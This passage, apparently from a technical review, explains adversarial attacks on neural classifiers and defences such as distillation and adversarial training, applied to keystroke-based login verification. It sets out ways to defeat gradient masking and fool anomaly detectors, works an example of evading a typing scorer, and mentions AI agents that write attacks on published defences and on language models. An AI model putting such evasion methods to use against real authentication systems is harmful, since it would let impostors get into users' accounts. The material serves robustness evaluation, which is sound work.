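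They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. JSMA's success rate fell as the temperature rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found. But the size of the change that the new Euclidean attack needed was almost uncorrelated with temperature (−0.05). Raising the temperature had therefore weakened JSMA without moving adversarial examples further from the original inputs.

Dividing the logits by T restores the gradient for JSMA, but FGSM still failed against distilled networks after the same correction, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. Vanishing gradients may not be the only reason that weak attacks fail. FGSM is a poor test in any case, because even on the ordinary MNIST network, with a free choice of step size, it reached a randomly chosen target only 42% of the time.

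### Transferring attacks from an undefended network

An attacker can also avoid using the defended network's gradients by computing adversarial examples on a different network. Examples that fool one network often fool another that performs the same task, and Carlini and Wagner expected this to happen more often when the first network misclassifies them with high confidence. An example that barely crosses the first network's decision boundary may fall on the correct side of the second's, and raising the attack's confidence parameter κ pushes the example further past the first boundary.

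"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" first tested transfer between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training data. The share of adversarial examples that transferred rose steadily with κ, the attack's confidence parameter, and came close to 100% at about κ = 20. When the second network was replaced with a distilled one, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40. Distillation thus made transfer harder but did not prevent it. A higher κ also requires a larger change to the input, so a strict limit on perturbation size would lower these rates.

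For a login system, this attack may matter more than the white-box attack because it suits the malware author described earlier, who records mouse movements but never sees the classifier.

### How far the replies answer the objection

Papernot and McDaniel's short report on FGSM, dated 19 July 2016, does not mention Carlini and Wagner's first paper, from the same month, or test its attack. A network without usable gradients can stop FGSM even when adversarial examples lie nearby, so FGSM's low success rates do not resolve the objection.

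In their 2017 paper, Papernot and McDaniel accept that defensive distillation fails in two ways. Adversarial examples crafted on an undefended surrogate model transfer to the distilled one, and distillation masks gradients, making them useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Their new version trains at temperature T = 1 to avoid inflated logits.

The tests used FGSM, JSMA and an optimisation attack based on Carlini and Wagner's. These attacks succeeded against the undefended MNIST network 90.8%, 92.2% and 96.0% of the time, respectively. The defended network correctly classified or flagged a large share of the FGSM and JSMA examples whose perturbations had a Euclidean norm below 4. The optimisation attack still succeeded when κ was between 2 and 2.5. That range is narrow, but attackers choose κ and can try several values.

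The best evidence for the new version comes from its transfer tests. Papernot and McDaniel computed attacks on surrogates with the same architecture and training data, some defended and some not. These attacks fooled the new network about as often as attacks computed on the network itself. If its gradients had been misleading, the transferred attacks should have succeeded clearly more often. The results are therefore substantial evidence against gradient masking on MNIST. They are much weaker evidence of robustness, because Papernot and McDaniel ran existing attacks on the new network and did not design one to get around the outlier class.

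### Gradient masking in other defences

Many later defences had the same flaw. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the machine learning conference ICLR 2018 that were claimed to withstand white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

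"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" distinguishes three kinds of obfuscated gradient and gives a way round each. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some step in the defence is not differentiable or is numerically unstable. The rounding to zero in distilled networks is an example. Behavioural systems could easily produce shattered gradients by accident. For example, if a typing system rounds every timing to the nearest 10 milliseconds before classification, a small change to a timing usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

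The attacker's remedy is to run the rounding step normally when computing the output, but to treat it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. If *r* is the rounding step and *h* the network after it, then

∇h(r(*x*)) ≈ ∇h evaluated at r(*x*)

The approximation works because r(*x*) is close to *x*. If the step changes its input more drastically, the attacker replaces the step with a smooth function of similar shape. Athalye and colleagues call the method backward pass differentiable approximation.

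Thermometer encoding is a defence that turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. Its designers reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR10 images under attacks that changed each pixel by up to 0.031, but a new attack reduced this to 0%. They reported 80% when they combined the encoding with adversarial training, and the new attack cut that to 30%. Adversarial training alone gave about 50%. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the network never learned to resist a strong one.

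Defences that make random choices at each prediction produce stochastic gradients. A gradient computed from one random choice may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages gradients over several choices. One such defence resized and padded each image at random before classification. Its designers tested attacks on small sets of fixed resizings and dismissed a broader attack as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues ran the broader attack by sampling new resizings at each step, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%.

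Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence processes the input repeatedly in a loop, for example to clean it up before classification. The attacker can skip the loop when computing the gradient, or search only among inputs that the loop would leave unchanged.

The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. The stronger one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR10 against perturbations of up to 0.031, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce its accuracy below what its designers had claimed.

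### Adaptive tests that were too weak

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost every new defence came with an adaptive test by 2020, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. They re-examined 13 defences from leading conferences and circumvented all of them, using only techniques that other researchers had already published. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks have broken more than 50 published defences.

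One of the 13 defences was designed to make its gradients useless to attackers. In each layer it kept only the largest values and set the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the input could activate different neurons and make the output jump. Its designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack when they combined it with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points around the input at each step of the attack, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

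Another defence resembled distillation more closely. It passed its output *y* through log(exp(*y*)), which is mathematically equal to *y*, but computing it produced unstable gradients, an effect the designers had not intended. The defence failed when Tramèr and colleagues removed this step from their copy.

A third defence added random noise to each input and rejected inputs whose logits changed in an unusual way. Its designers reported that it detected 71.4% of attacks. Standard attacks were easy to detect because PGD produces examples that the model classifies with unusually high confidence, while Carlini and Wagner's attack produces examples unusually close to the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues made each attacked image reproduce the logits of an ordinary image from another class. Once they also included the noise in the search, the detector caught none of the attacks. A login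 system that pairs its classifier with an anomaly detector would need to be tested against the equivalent attack, which copies the logits of the genuine user's samples.

A fourth defence had a simpler weakness because it was randomised. When Tramèr and colleagues submitted the same unaltered image repeatedly, the defence misclassified it 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could keep submitting the same input until it was misclassified. A login system that makes random choices and allows unlimited attempts would have the same problem.

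Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each one must target the weakest part of a particular defence. They pointed to AutoAttack, which only partly succeeded against two defences that they broke completely.

AI agents have since weakened that conclusion, and the designer of a login system can no longer assume that a tailored attack requires an expert's time. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, gave agents the description and code of published defences and asked them to write working attacks. In the March version, the best agent succeeded against 21% of 51 real implementations. In the later conference version, a combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of a set rewritten as teaching exercises. *Claudini* (2026) describes an agent that invents algorithms for attacking language models, and these outperform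 earlier ones. Expert judgement still mattered in late 2025, when *The Attacker Moves Second* reported that people routinely found attacks on language models where automated methods had failed.

### Tests a defence should pass

The best-known checklist is in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which describes its items as "neither necessary nor sufficient". Researchers still use it. For example, *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) follows its advice to run adaptive and varied attacks and check that they have converged. Work from 2025 and 2026 has added stricter settings and better tools, but the basic rules are the same. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, calls gradient masking "still evolving" and finds no single procedure that covers every kind of defence.

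Testers should recompute the attack on the defended system, because adversarial examples made for an undefended network are only a weak test of the defended one. The attack should include every step between the sensor and the decision, such as rounding, filtering and anomaly detection. For typing, the attacker should change the times of key events and recompute the features from them, so that a keyboard could produce the result. Athalye and colleagues argue that a credible test gives the attacker at least the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to query the model. If the designer changes the defence after the test, testers must change the attack too.

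**The loss should match the attacker's goal.** A higher loss should always mean a more successful attack. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues studied had a separate detector for each class. Its designers' attack tried to raise the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors, although the attacker needed to fool only one. When Tramèr and colleagues targeted each class in turn, accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11% in one version of the defence and from 55% to 37% in another. In verification, the attacker needs only a score on the accepted side of the threshold. For TypeNet, the attack can directly minimise the average distance to the enrolled samples.

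**Adaptive attacks should run many steps from several starting points.** The original test of the defence that kept only the largest values used 20 to 40 steps and a single start. Tramèr and colleagues note that repeated starts often lower accuracy by 10% or more. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 steps, as needed for the attack to converge. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) varies the number from 10 to 500 and tries three kinds of loss. Two of the rival methods it compares lost accuracy sharply as the steps increased, so a ten-step test would have overstated their robustness.

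The attack software also needs checking. Tramèr and colleagues found that the designers' version of PGD for one of the 13 defences left out the usual step of taking the gradient's sign. This version succeeded 8.5% of the time with the standard training loss and more than 32% of the time with a loss based on logits, a far wider gap than normal. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, which ranks attack implementations by how well they expose a model's weaknesses.

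A white-box attacker knows everything a black-box attacker knows, so white-box attacks should do at least as well. If transferred or query-based attacks do better, the gradients are probably misleading. Thermometer encoding showed this pattern before anyone broke it. Its designers' white-box attack left the model with 80% accuracy, while examples transferred from another network left it with 67%. *Fluently Lying* (2026) still treats this pattern as the primary sign of obfuscated gradients. Two related signs are a one-step attack that beats an iterative one, and a random search that finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.

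Passing a transfer test is much weaker evidence than failing one. Carlini and Wagner achieved complete transfer on MNIST, but Tramèr and colleagues report that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time. A defence with a true accuracy of 10% under attack could therefore withstand half of the transferred attacks and seem much stronger than it is. Attacking the defended system directly with queries is a better test.

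A sample should count as safe only if it withstands every attack. If two attacks each succeed on 30% of the impostor samples, but on different ones, reporting them separately gives an attack rejection rate of 70% for each. An attacker who tries both succeeds on 60% of the samples, so the true rate is at most 40%.

Increasing the budget until the attack should always succeed tests the attack more than the defence. With MNIST pixels between 0 and 1, a budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every digit into the same grey square, which no classifier can read. Yet in one defence's original evaluation, attacks at this budget failed to bring accuracy to 0%, and Tramèr and colleagues took this as evidence that the attacks were too weak. In verification, a large enough budget lets the attacker turn an impostor's sample into an exact copy of one the system has accepted from the genuine user, so the attack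 rejection rate should fall to zero. If it levels off at 40%, the attack is getting stuck, and the rejection rates measured at smaller budgets are probably too high as well.

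## How does adversarial training work, and what does it cost?

In adversarial training, developers attack a network during training and add the altered samples to the training data with their correct labels. A typing classifier, for example, would train on impostors' samples altered to pass as genuine but still labelled "impostor". Adversarial training is meant to move the decision boundary, whereas defensive distillation mainly hid the gradients from attackers. The best version of adversarial training kept its claimed accuracy when Athalye and colleagues attacked it in 2018.

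Szegedy and colleagues, who first described adversarial examples, had already tried training on them, but their attack was too slow to run inside a training loop. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made adversarial training practical with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an attack that needs only one gradient computation.

### The min-max objective

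Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small on real samples. Adversarial training looks for weights that make it small on the worst permitted version of each sample. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖≤ε} L(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

where E is the average over samples *x* with labels *y*, L is the loss and δ is the attacker's change. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. If the inner maximum is low enough for a sample, no change within the budget ε can flip the decision, whatever method an attacker uses to search for one. But for a neural network nobody can compute that maximum exactly at reasonable cost. Training relies on an attack to approximate it, so the result is an estimate of robustness and carries no guarantee.

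One training step on a batch of samples goes as follows:

1. Move each sample to a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and move every feature by a step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back to the budget: any feature now more than ε from its original value returns to exactly ε from it. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as often as planned.
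4. Keep the altered samples fixed, compute the gradient of their loss with respect to the weights, and update the weights.

The next batch faces an attack on the updated network, so the attacks keep adapting to the defence.

Step 4 holds the attack fixed, even though changing the weights would also change the best attack. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this if the loss is smooth and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked samples still fell steadily during training.

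### A typing scorer with three features

A linear scorer is simple enough to follow by hand. Suppose it reads three timings from two keystrokes: the first hold time *x*₁, the flight time *x*₂ and the second hold time *x*₃. The system standardises each timing by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, then computes

s(*x*) = 0.8*x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂ + 0.3*x*₃

and accepts the login if the score is above 0. An impostor with standardised timings of −0.25, 0.4 and 0.5 scores −0.20 − 0.20 + 0.15 = −0.25, so the system refuses.

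With a budget of ε = 0.2 under the maximum norm, the attacker raises the timings with positive weights and lowers the one with a negative weight, each by 0.2. The timings become −0.05, 0.2 and 0.7, the score becomes −0.04 − 0.10 + 0.21 = 0.07, and the system accepts. The score has risen by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32. No other change within the budget can raise it further, because each timing has moved by the full 0.2 in the direction that increases the score.

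If one standard deviation is 25 milliseconds, ε is 5 milliseconds per interval. The attacker holds both keys 5 milliseconds longer and shortens the gap between them by 5. These three intervals can vary independently, so a keyboard can produce these timings.

Random changes of the same size would rarely work. If each timing moved 5 milliseconds up or down at random, only one of the eight combinations would raise the score by more than the 0.25 the impostor needs. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that the effect of the best attack grows with the number of features. With 54 timings and the same average weight, the score could move by up to 5.76, although the timings of a real password depend on one another and could not all move freely.

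Suppose the training loss is log(1 + exp(−*y* · s)), where *y* is 1 for the genuine user and −1 for an impostor. The scorer also has an adjustable constant, which starts at 0. After one update on the attacked sample with a learning rate of 0.1, the weights are 0.803, −0.510 and 0.264, and the constant is −0.052. The attacked sample now scores −0.009, so the system refuses it.

### How worst-case training penalises weights

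In the linear case the attack lowers *y* · s by the same amount for every sample, so the worst-case loss has an exact formula:

log(1 + exp(−*y* · s(*x*) + ε · Σ|w_j|))

Training can lower this loss by separating the two classes more widely or by reducing the sum of the absolute weights. L1 regularisation adds a multiple of the same sum to the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues explain that adversarial training instead puts the penalty inside the loss, where it fades once the scorer is confident. The attack raises the loss from 0.576 to 0.729 for the impostor at −0.25, but only from 0.0067 to 0.0092 for an impostor at −5. An ordinary L1 penalty would keep shrinking the weights at full strength. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied one to the first layer of an MNIST network, even a coefficient of 0.0025 left the training error above 5%, although adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25.

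A rough calculation shows which timings lose weight. Suppose the genuine user's average for one timing differs from the impostors' by *d* standard deviations, and the threshold is midway between them. The timing then adds |w| · *d*/2 to the average margin, and the attacker can remove |w| · ε. At ε = 0.2, the timing helps only if *d* is more than 0.4, or 10 milliseconds. An ordinary scorer could use a timing that differs by 6 milliseconds, but adversarial training tends to discard it. The calculation ignores correlations between timings, but it shows how a scorer can lose accuracy on unaltered samples (clean accuracy) as it becomes more robust.

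### FGSM training and PGD training

In a neural network the gradient changes from point to point, so one step in its direction may not lead to the worst input. FGSM takes that step anyway:

*x*′ = *x* + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, *x*, *y*))

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on an equal mix of clean and attacked samples. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise in place of the attack left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. The error on clean digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%. But all these attacks took a single step, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%.

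Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps:

*x*ᵗ⁺¹ = Π(*x*ᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, *x*ᵗ, *y*)))

Π is the projection from step 3. Under the maximum norm it limits the change in each feature to ε separately, while under the Euclidean norm it shortens the whole change to length ε if it is longer. In the typing example with α = 0.15, a timing that starts at its original value has changed by 0.15 after the first step and 0.30 after the second, and the projection then reduces the change to 0.20. FGSM reaches the same point in one step because the gradient of a linear scorer is the same everywhere.

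Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR10 network with seven PGD steps and a budget of 8/255 of the pixel range. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Networks they trained on FGSM examples with large budgets had no robustness to PGD.

Mądry and colleagues also tested whether PGD comes close to the true inner maximum. For several images, they started PGD from 100,000 random points within the budget. The searches ended at many different points, but with very similar losses. They conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will withstand any attack that relies only on gradients. The similar losses are reasonable evidence about what gradient attacks can find, but they do not rule out rare inputs with a much higher loss.

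### TRADES

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) divides the errors under attack into two parts. Natural error counts samples the classifier gets wrong without an attack. Boundary error counts samples it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. In the typing example, an impostor who scores 0.1 without an attack adds to the natural error, while the impostor at −0.25 adds to the boundary error.

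Their method, TRADES, minimises the average of

L(f(*x*), *y*) + (1/λ) · max_{‖*x*′−*x*‖≤ε} L(f(*x*), f(*x*′))

where f gives the network's predictions. The attack tries to move the prediction for *x*′ away from the prediction for *x*, whatever the label. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes this comparison as a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities. Because it needs no label, developers can also apply it to unlabelled recordings. The attack starts from a slightly displaced copy of *x*, since the gradient is zero where the two predictions are identical.

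The factor 1/λ sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness. Zhang and colleagues varied it on CIFAR10, with a budget of 0.031 and an attack of 20 PGD steps:

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

With a larger network and 1/λ = 6, TRADES reached 56.61% accuracy under attack and 84.92% on clean images, compared with 47.04% and 87.30% for the network of Mądry and colleagues.

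Most of TRADES's gain in robustness over ordinary PGD training depended on when training stopped. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) stopped PGD training at its best point and measured an error of 43.2% under attack, compared with the 43.4% reported for TRADES. The method's adjustable balance between accuracy and robustness remains useful, and later record-setting networks also used the TRADES loss.

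### Catastrophic overfitting

Each PGD step needs another gradient computation, so training with a single step is tempting. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that it can work if the attack starts from a random point, but that small changes to the recipe make it fail completely. They trained CIFAR10 networks with a budget of 8/255 and tested them with 50 PGD steps and ten restarts:

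| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 min |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 min |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 min |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 min |
| Seven PGD steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 min |

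Wong and colleagues called the failure catastrophic overfitting. According to *SORA* (2026), robustness to multi-step attacks drops to zero within a few epochs (passes through the training data), while robustness to FGSM rises quickly.

FGSM from the original input shifts nearly every feature by exactly ε, so the training data contain almost no smaller shifts. A step of 16/255 from a random start also ends at the edge of the budget. Training can then lower the loss by changing the network's output so that following the gradient from the starting point no longer produces an input that fools the network. A typing network could refuse impostors whose timings have shifted by exactly 5 milliseconds and still accept some whose timings have shifted by 3. This is another form of gradient masking. It cannot happen to the linear scorer, because FGSM always finds that scorer's true worst case.

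Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded the failure in a CIFAR10 run where accuracy under ten PGD steps fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch. In a repeat with more frequent measurements, it fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights gradually from a robust average of recent values to the collapsed ones. About three quarters of the robustness disappeared along the way, but the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, so minimising it would do little to move the weights back.

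A designer who trains and tests a login system with FGSM would see test results improve throughout such a collapse. Testing with a weak iterative attack can also be misleading. In Pan's run, accuracy under three PGD steps rose to 86%, while ten steps defeated the network.

Researchers have tried random starts, variable step sizes and extra terms in the loss, with partial success. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) changes the shape of the single step and reaches 49.62% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, using 1.42 times as much computation as FGSM training. The same training setup with an ordinary FGSM step collapsed in one of three runs. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), a noisy one-step method nearly matched ten-step training at three of four perturbation sizes on CIFAR-100, a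 similar dataset with 100 classes. At the hardest size, its accuracy fell to 0%, compared with 4.13% for ten-step training.

Pan's remedy is to check robustness after every epoch and reset the weights to their running average when robustness drops. Combined with a training method designed for it, the remedy prevented collapse in every run and reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack. Without the remedy, the same training method collapsed in half of its CIFAR10 runs. The remedy did not work for plain FGSM training.

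### Computation, network size and clean accuracy

Training with N attack steps needs roughly N times as many gradient computations as ordinary training. Wong and colleagues estimated that, on their own graphics card, the original CIFAR10 training by Mądry and colleagues would take 83 hours. Better schedules and lower-precision arithmetic cut seven-step training to the 69 minutes in the table. A network that takes 54 typing intervals as input is far smaller than an image classifier, so training time should matter less for typing than for gait recorded on video. Once trained, the network runs as fast as an undefended one.

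Adversarial training can fail on small networks. A robust decision boundary has to keep a distance from every sample, so it may need a more complicated shape than an ordinary one. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some gave the same answer for every input, even though the same networks were accurate after ordinary training. A compact classifier for a phone or watch could fail in the same way.

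*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared nearly all of 186 robust models with ordinary models of the same or a related architecture to estimate how much clean accuracy they lose. Under the maximum norm, robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR10, 8.5 on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half the comparisons used a related architecture because no figure existed for the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap fell to 14.0 points and the other two barely changed. A login system with a comparable loss would refuse more genuine users or accept more impostors, even when nobody is attacking the classifier.

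The loss of clean accuracy depends on how far apart the classes are. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which inputs lie on a line and the correct class alternates every ε. An attacker can flip every answer of a classifier that makes no errors on clean inputs. A classifier that always gives the same answer is more robust, because it is wrong only half the time, with or without an attack. On MNIST, where the digits are easy to separate, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 reduced TRADES's clean accuracy by only 0.25 points. In typing data, if two people's samples differ by less than 2ε on every timing, an attacker can change both into the same sample, so no classifier can be robust for both.

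### Robust overfitting and the need for data

PGD training has a slower failure of its own. After a certain point, the loss on attacked training samples continues to fall while the error on attacked test samples rises. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset | Budget (maximum norm) | Lowest error under attack | Error at the end of training |
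|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The error also rose with TRADES, from 44.1% to 50.6% on CIFAR10. Rice and colleagues tried weight penalties and several ways of varying the training images, but none worked better on its own than stopping early. Adding unlabelled data sometimes did, although the results fluctuated widely between epochs. Early stopping requires held-out samples to attack during training, and setting these aside is difficult when a behavioural dataset is small.

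Robustness also improves with the amount of training data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained on 300 million synthetic CIFAR10 images. Their best network took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train and reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, three points above the previous record. They estimated that reaching human-level performance using the methods of the time would take about 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 top graphics processors.

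Their projections level off near 90%, as did human performance in their small study. In about a tenth of the attacked images, the attack had made the original label wrong, for example because a horse no longer looked like a horse. The equivalent in typing is an impostor's sample altered until it could plausibly be the genuine user's. A classifier that rejected this sample would also have to reject the genuine user.

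### Other norms and larger budgets

Adversarial training protects mainly against the changes it trains on. The typing scorer shows why this protection can fail under a different norm. One scorer might have weights 1.6, 0 and 0, and another 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5. The absolute weights sum to 1.6 in both, so a 5-millisecond change to every timing moves either score by up to 0.32. But if an attacker changes only the first hold time, by 10 milliseconds, the first score moves by 0.64 and the second by 0.24. Training under the maximum norm does not favour the second scorer. A Euclidean budget would, because the worst-case change is then ε · √(Σw_j²), which is 1.6ε for the first scorer and about 0.93ε for the second.

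Larger budgets cause a similar problem. Mądry and colleagues' networks did at least as well at budgets below the training budget, but accuracy on MNIST dropped sharply soon after the budget exceeded 0.3. The MNIST network also seemed to withstand quite large Euclidean changes, although this part of the evaluation used only PGD, which gradient masking could have weakened.

Training with a larger ε protects against larger perturbations but discards more information. In the rough calculation above, with an ε of one standard deviation, or 25 milliseconds, a timing would stay useful only if the genuine user's average differed from the impostors' by more than 50 milliseconds.

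### AutoAttack and current benchmark scores

Researchers now usually compare robust image classifiers with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* lists them:

- Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with the standard training loss.
- A second Auto-PGD, which aims at particular wrong classes and uses a ratio of differences between logits. Multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so the enlarged logits of a distilled network would not stop it.
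- Fast Adaptive Boundary, which looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary.
- Square Attack, which changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. It uses no gradients.

AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that combining the attacks makes gradient masking unlikely to have inflated a score, though a fixed set of attacks can still miss a weakness that an adaptive attack would find. Ordinary networks have almost no resistance. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), AutoAttack reduced nearly all of them to below 10% accuracy.

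Bunzel collected the top results from RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, in July 2026:

| Dataset | Budget | Best accuracy under AutoAttack | Same model on clean images | Best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 8/255, maximum norm | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR10 | 0.5, Euclidean norm | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255, maximum norm | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
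| ImageNet | 4/255, maximum norm | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.00% |

The newest entries on the leaderboard, including all four leading models, date from 2024. Much of the newer work, such as Pan's one-step training and the small CIFAR10 student model of Li and colleagues, aims for robustness with less computation.

The choice of attack can change which model appears more robust. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) retested ImageNet models on 1,000 images with a perturbation budget of 4/255. Under 100 steps of PGD, one model kept 48.4% accuracy and another kept 46.0%. Under AutoAttack, the first scored 42.4% and the second 43.1%, which reversed their order.

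### Why image scores do not transfer to behavioural data

A score of 75% on CIFAR10 is weak evidence of how a typing or gait classifier would perform under attack. The budget of 8/255 does not correspond to any particular number of milliseconds, and AutoAttack does not account for the links between typing intervals.

The task also differs from that of an image benchmark, which has fixed classes and counts every mistake equally. A login system has to assess people who weren't in its training data, and its operator cares separately about impostors accepted and genuine users refused. AutoAttack has to be modified for a two-class verifier because its ratio of logits needs at least four classes, and TypeNet has no class logits.

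Average accuracy, like the false acceptance rate, understates the risk from a deliberate attacker. If an attack succeeded on a quarter of impostor samples, an attacker with five independent samples would have a 76% chance that at least one worked. A white-box attacker could find out which samples worked before trying to log in.

Behavioural datasets are usually small, and they are harder to enlarge with synthetic data than image datasets are. Researchers can generate millions of pictures that still clearly show a horse, but synthetic typing is useful only if it preserves the habits that distinguish one person from another. The differences between people's habits may be no larger than the changes that adversarial training teaches the classifier to ignore.

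## How are the two defences fitted to typing and walking data?

An attacker can alter the pixels of an image independently, but the inputs to a typing or gait classifier depend on one another because software computes them from key events, video frames or sensor readings. A login system also has far fewer samples of each person than an image benchmark has of each class. Adversarial training therefore requires new decisions about which samples to attack, which changes to allow and how to label the results. Defensive distillation needs no attacks, but it needs class probabilities, which many behavioural systems do not produce.

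### A recipe for each defence on a typing verifier

Take a network that checks how one user types a ten-character password and has two classes, "genuine user" and "impostor". The designer has samples from the user and from other people who typed the same password. Adversarial training could go as follows:

1. Set aside some of the user's samples, preferably from a later week, and all the samples from several impostors.
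2. For each impostor sample in a training batch, compute the timings from the raw press and release times, and find how moving each event would change the score.
3. Move the events in the direction that makes the sample look more genuine, correct any that a keyboard could not produce, and repeat for ten steps or more.
4. Label the altered samples "impostor", mix them with unaltered samples of both classes, and update the weights.
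5. Continue with new batches, attacking the updated network each time.
6. Attack the impostor samples from step 1, and use the results, together with the user's own samples from step 1, to decide when to stop training and where to put the threshold.

This recipe alters only the impostors' samples, because an impostor at a login gains nothing from having the genuine user refused. In image benchmarks, by contrast, every class is attacked. Training on altered genuine samples that keep the label "genuine user" would widen the range of typing that the network accepts. That could reduce false rejections, but it would also leave more room for forgeries. Where people try to evade recognition by a camera, the designer would instead alter the recordings of the people the system should recognise.

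Qin and colleagues used a simpler procedure for their mouse-movement classifiers. They trained a small generator network to produce movements that fooled the classifier, added these movements to the training data and trained a new classifier. All the attacks in its training data were therefore made against the original classifier.

Defensive distillation involves fewer decisions than adversarial training. The designer trains the teacher on the same timings and the student on the teacher's probabilities, both at a high temperature (Qin and colleagues used T = 10), then sets the student's temperature to 1. The only new step is choosing an acceptance threshold for the student.

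That threshold should apply to the gap between the two logits, not to the probability. In the earlier two-class example, the student's gap of 40 gives an impostor probability of 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. In 32-bit arithmetic, the probability of "genuine user" rounds to exactly 1 for both this gap and a gap of 20, so an operator who wanted a stricter threshold could not separate the two samples by their probabilities.

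### Which changes a keyboard can produce

Moving the events themselves, as in step 3, keeps the timings consistent. In the first section's example, the typist pressed one key at 0 milliseconds, released it at 95 and pressed the next at 140. Suppose the attack moves the first release to 105 and the second press to 130. The first hold time becomes 105 milliseconds, the flight time 25 and the press-to-press interval 130, which is still the sum of the other two.

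Each release must still come after its press, so hold times can't be negative, though flight times can. The presses must follow the order of the text, and a key must come up before it can go down again. Shift must be down when the typist presses a key for a capital letter, or the password changes.

Monaco and Tappert (2016), in *Obfuscating Keystroke Time Intervals to Avoid Identification and Impersonation*, used a stricter rule. They wanted to hide typists' identities by delaying each key event by a random amount, and they required every press and release to stay in its original order:

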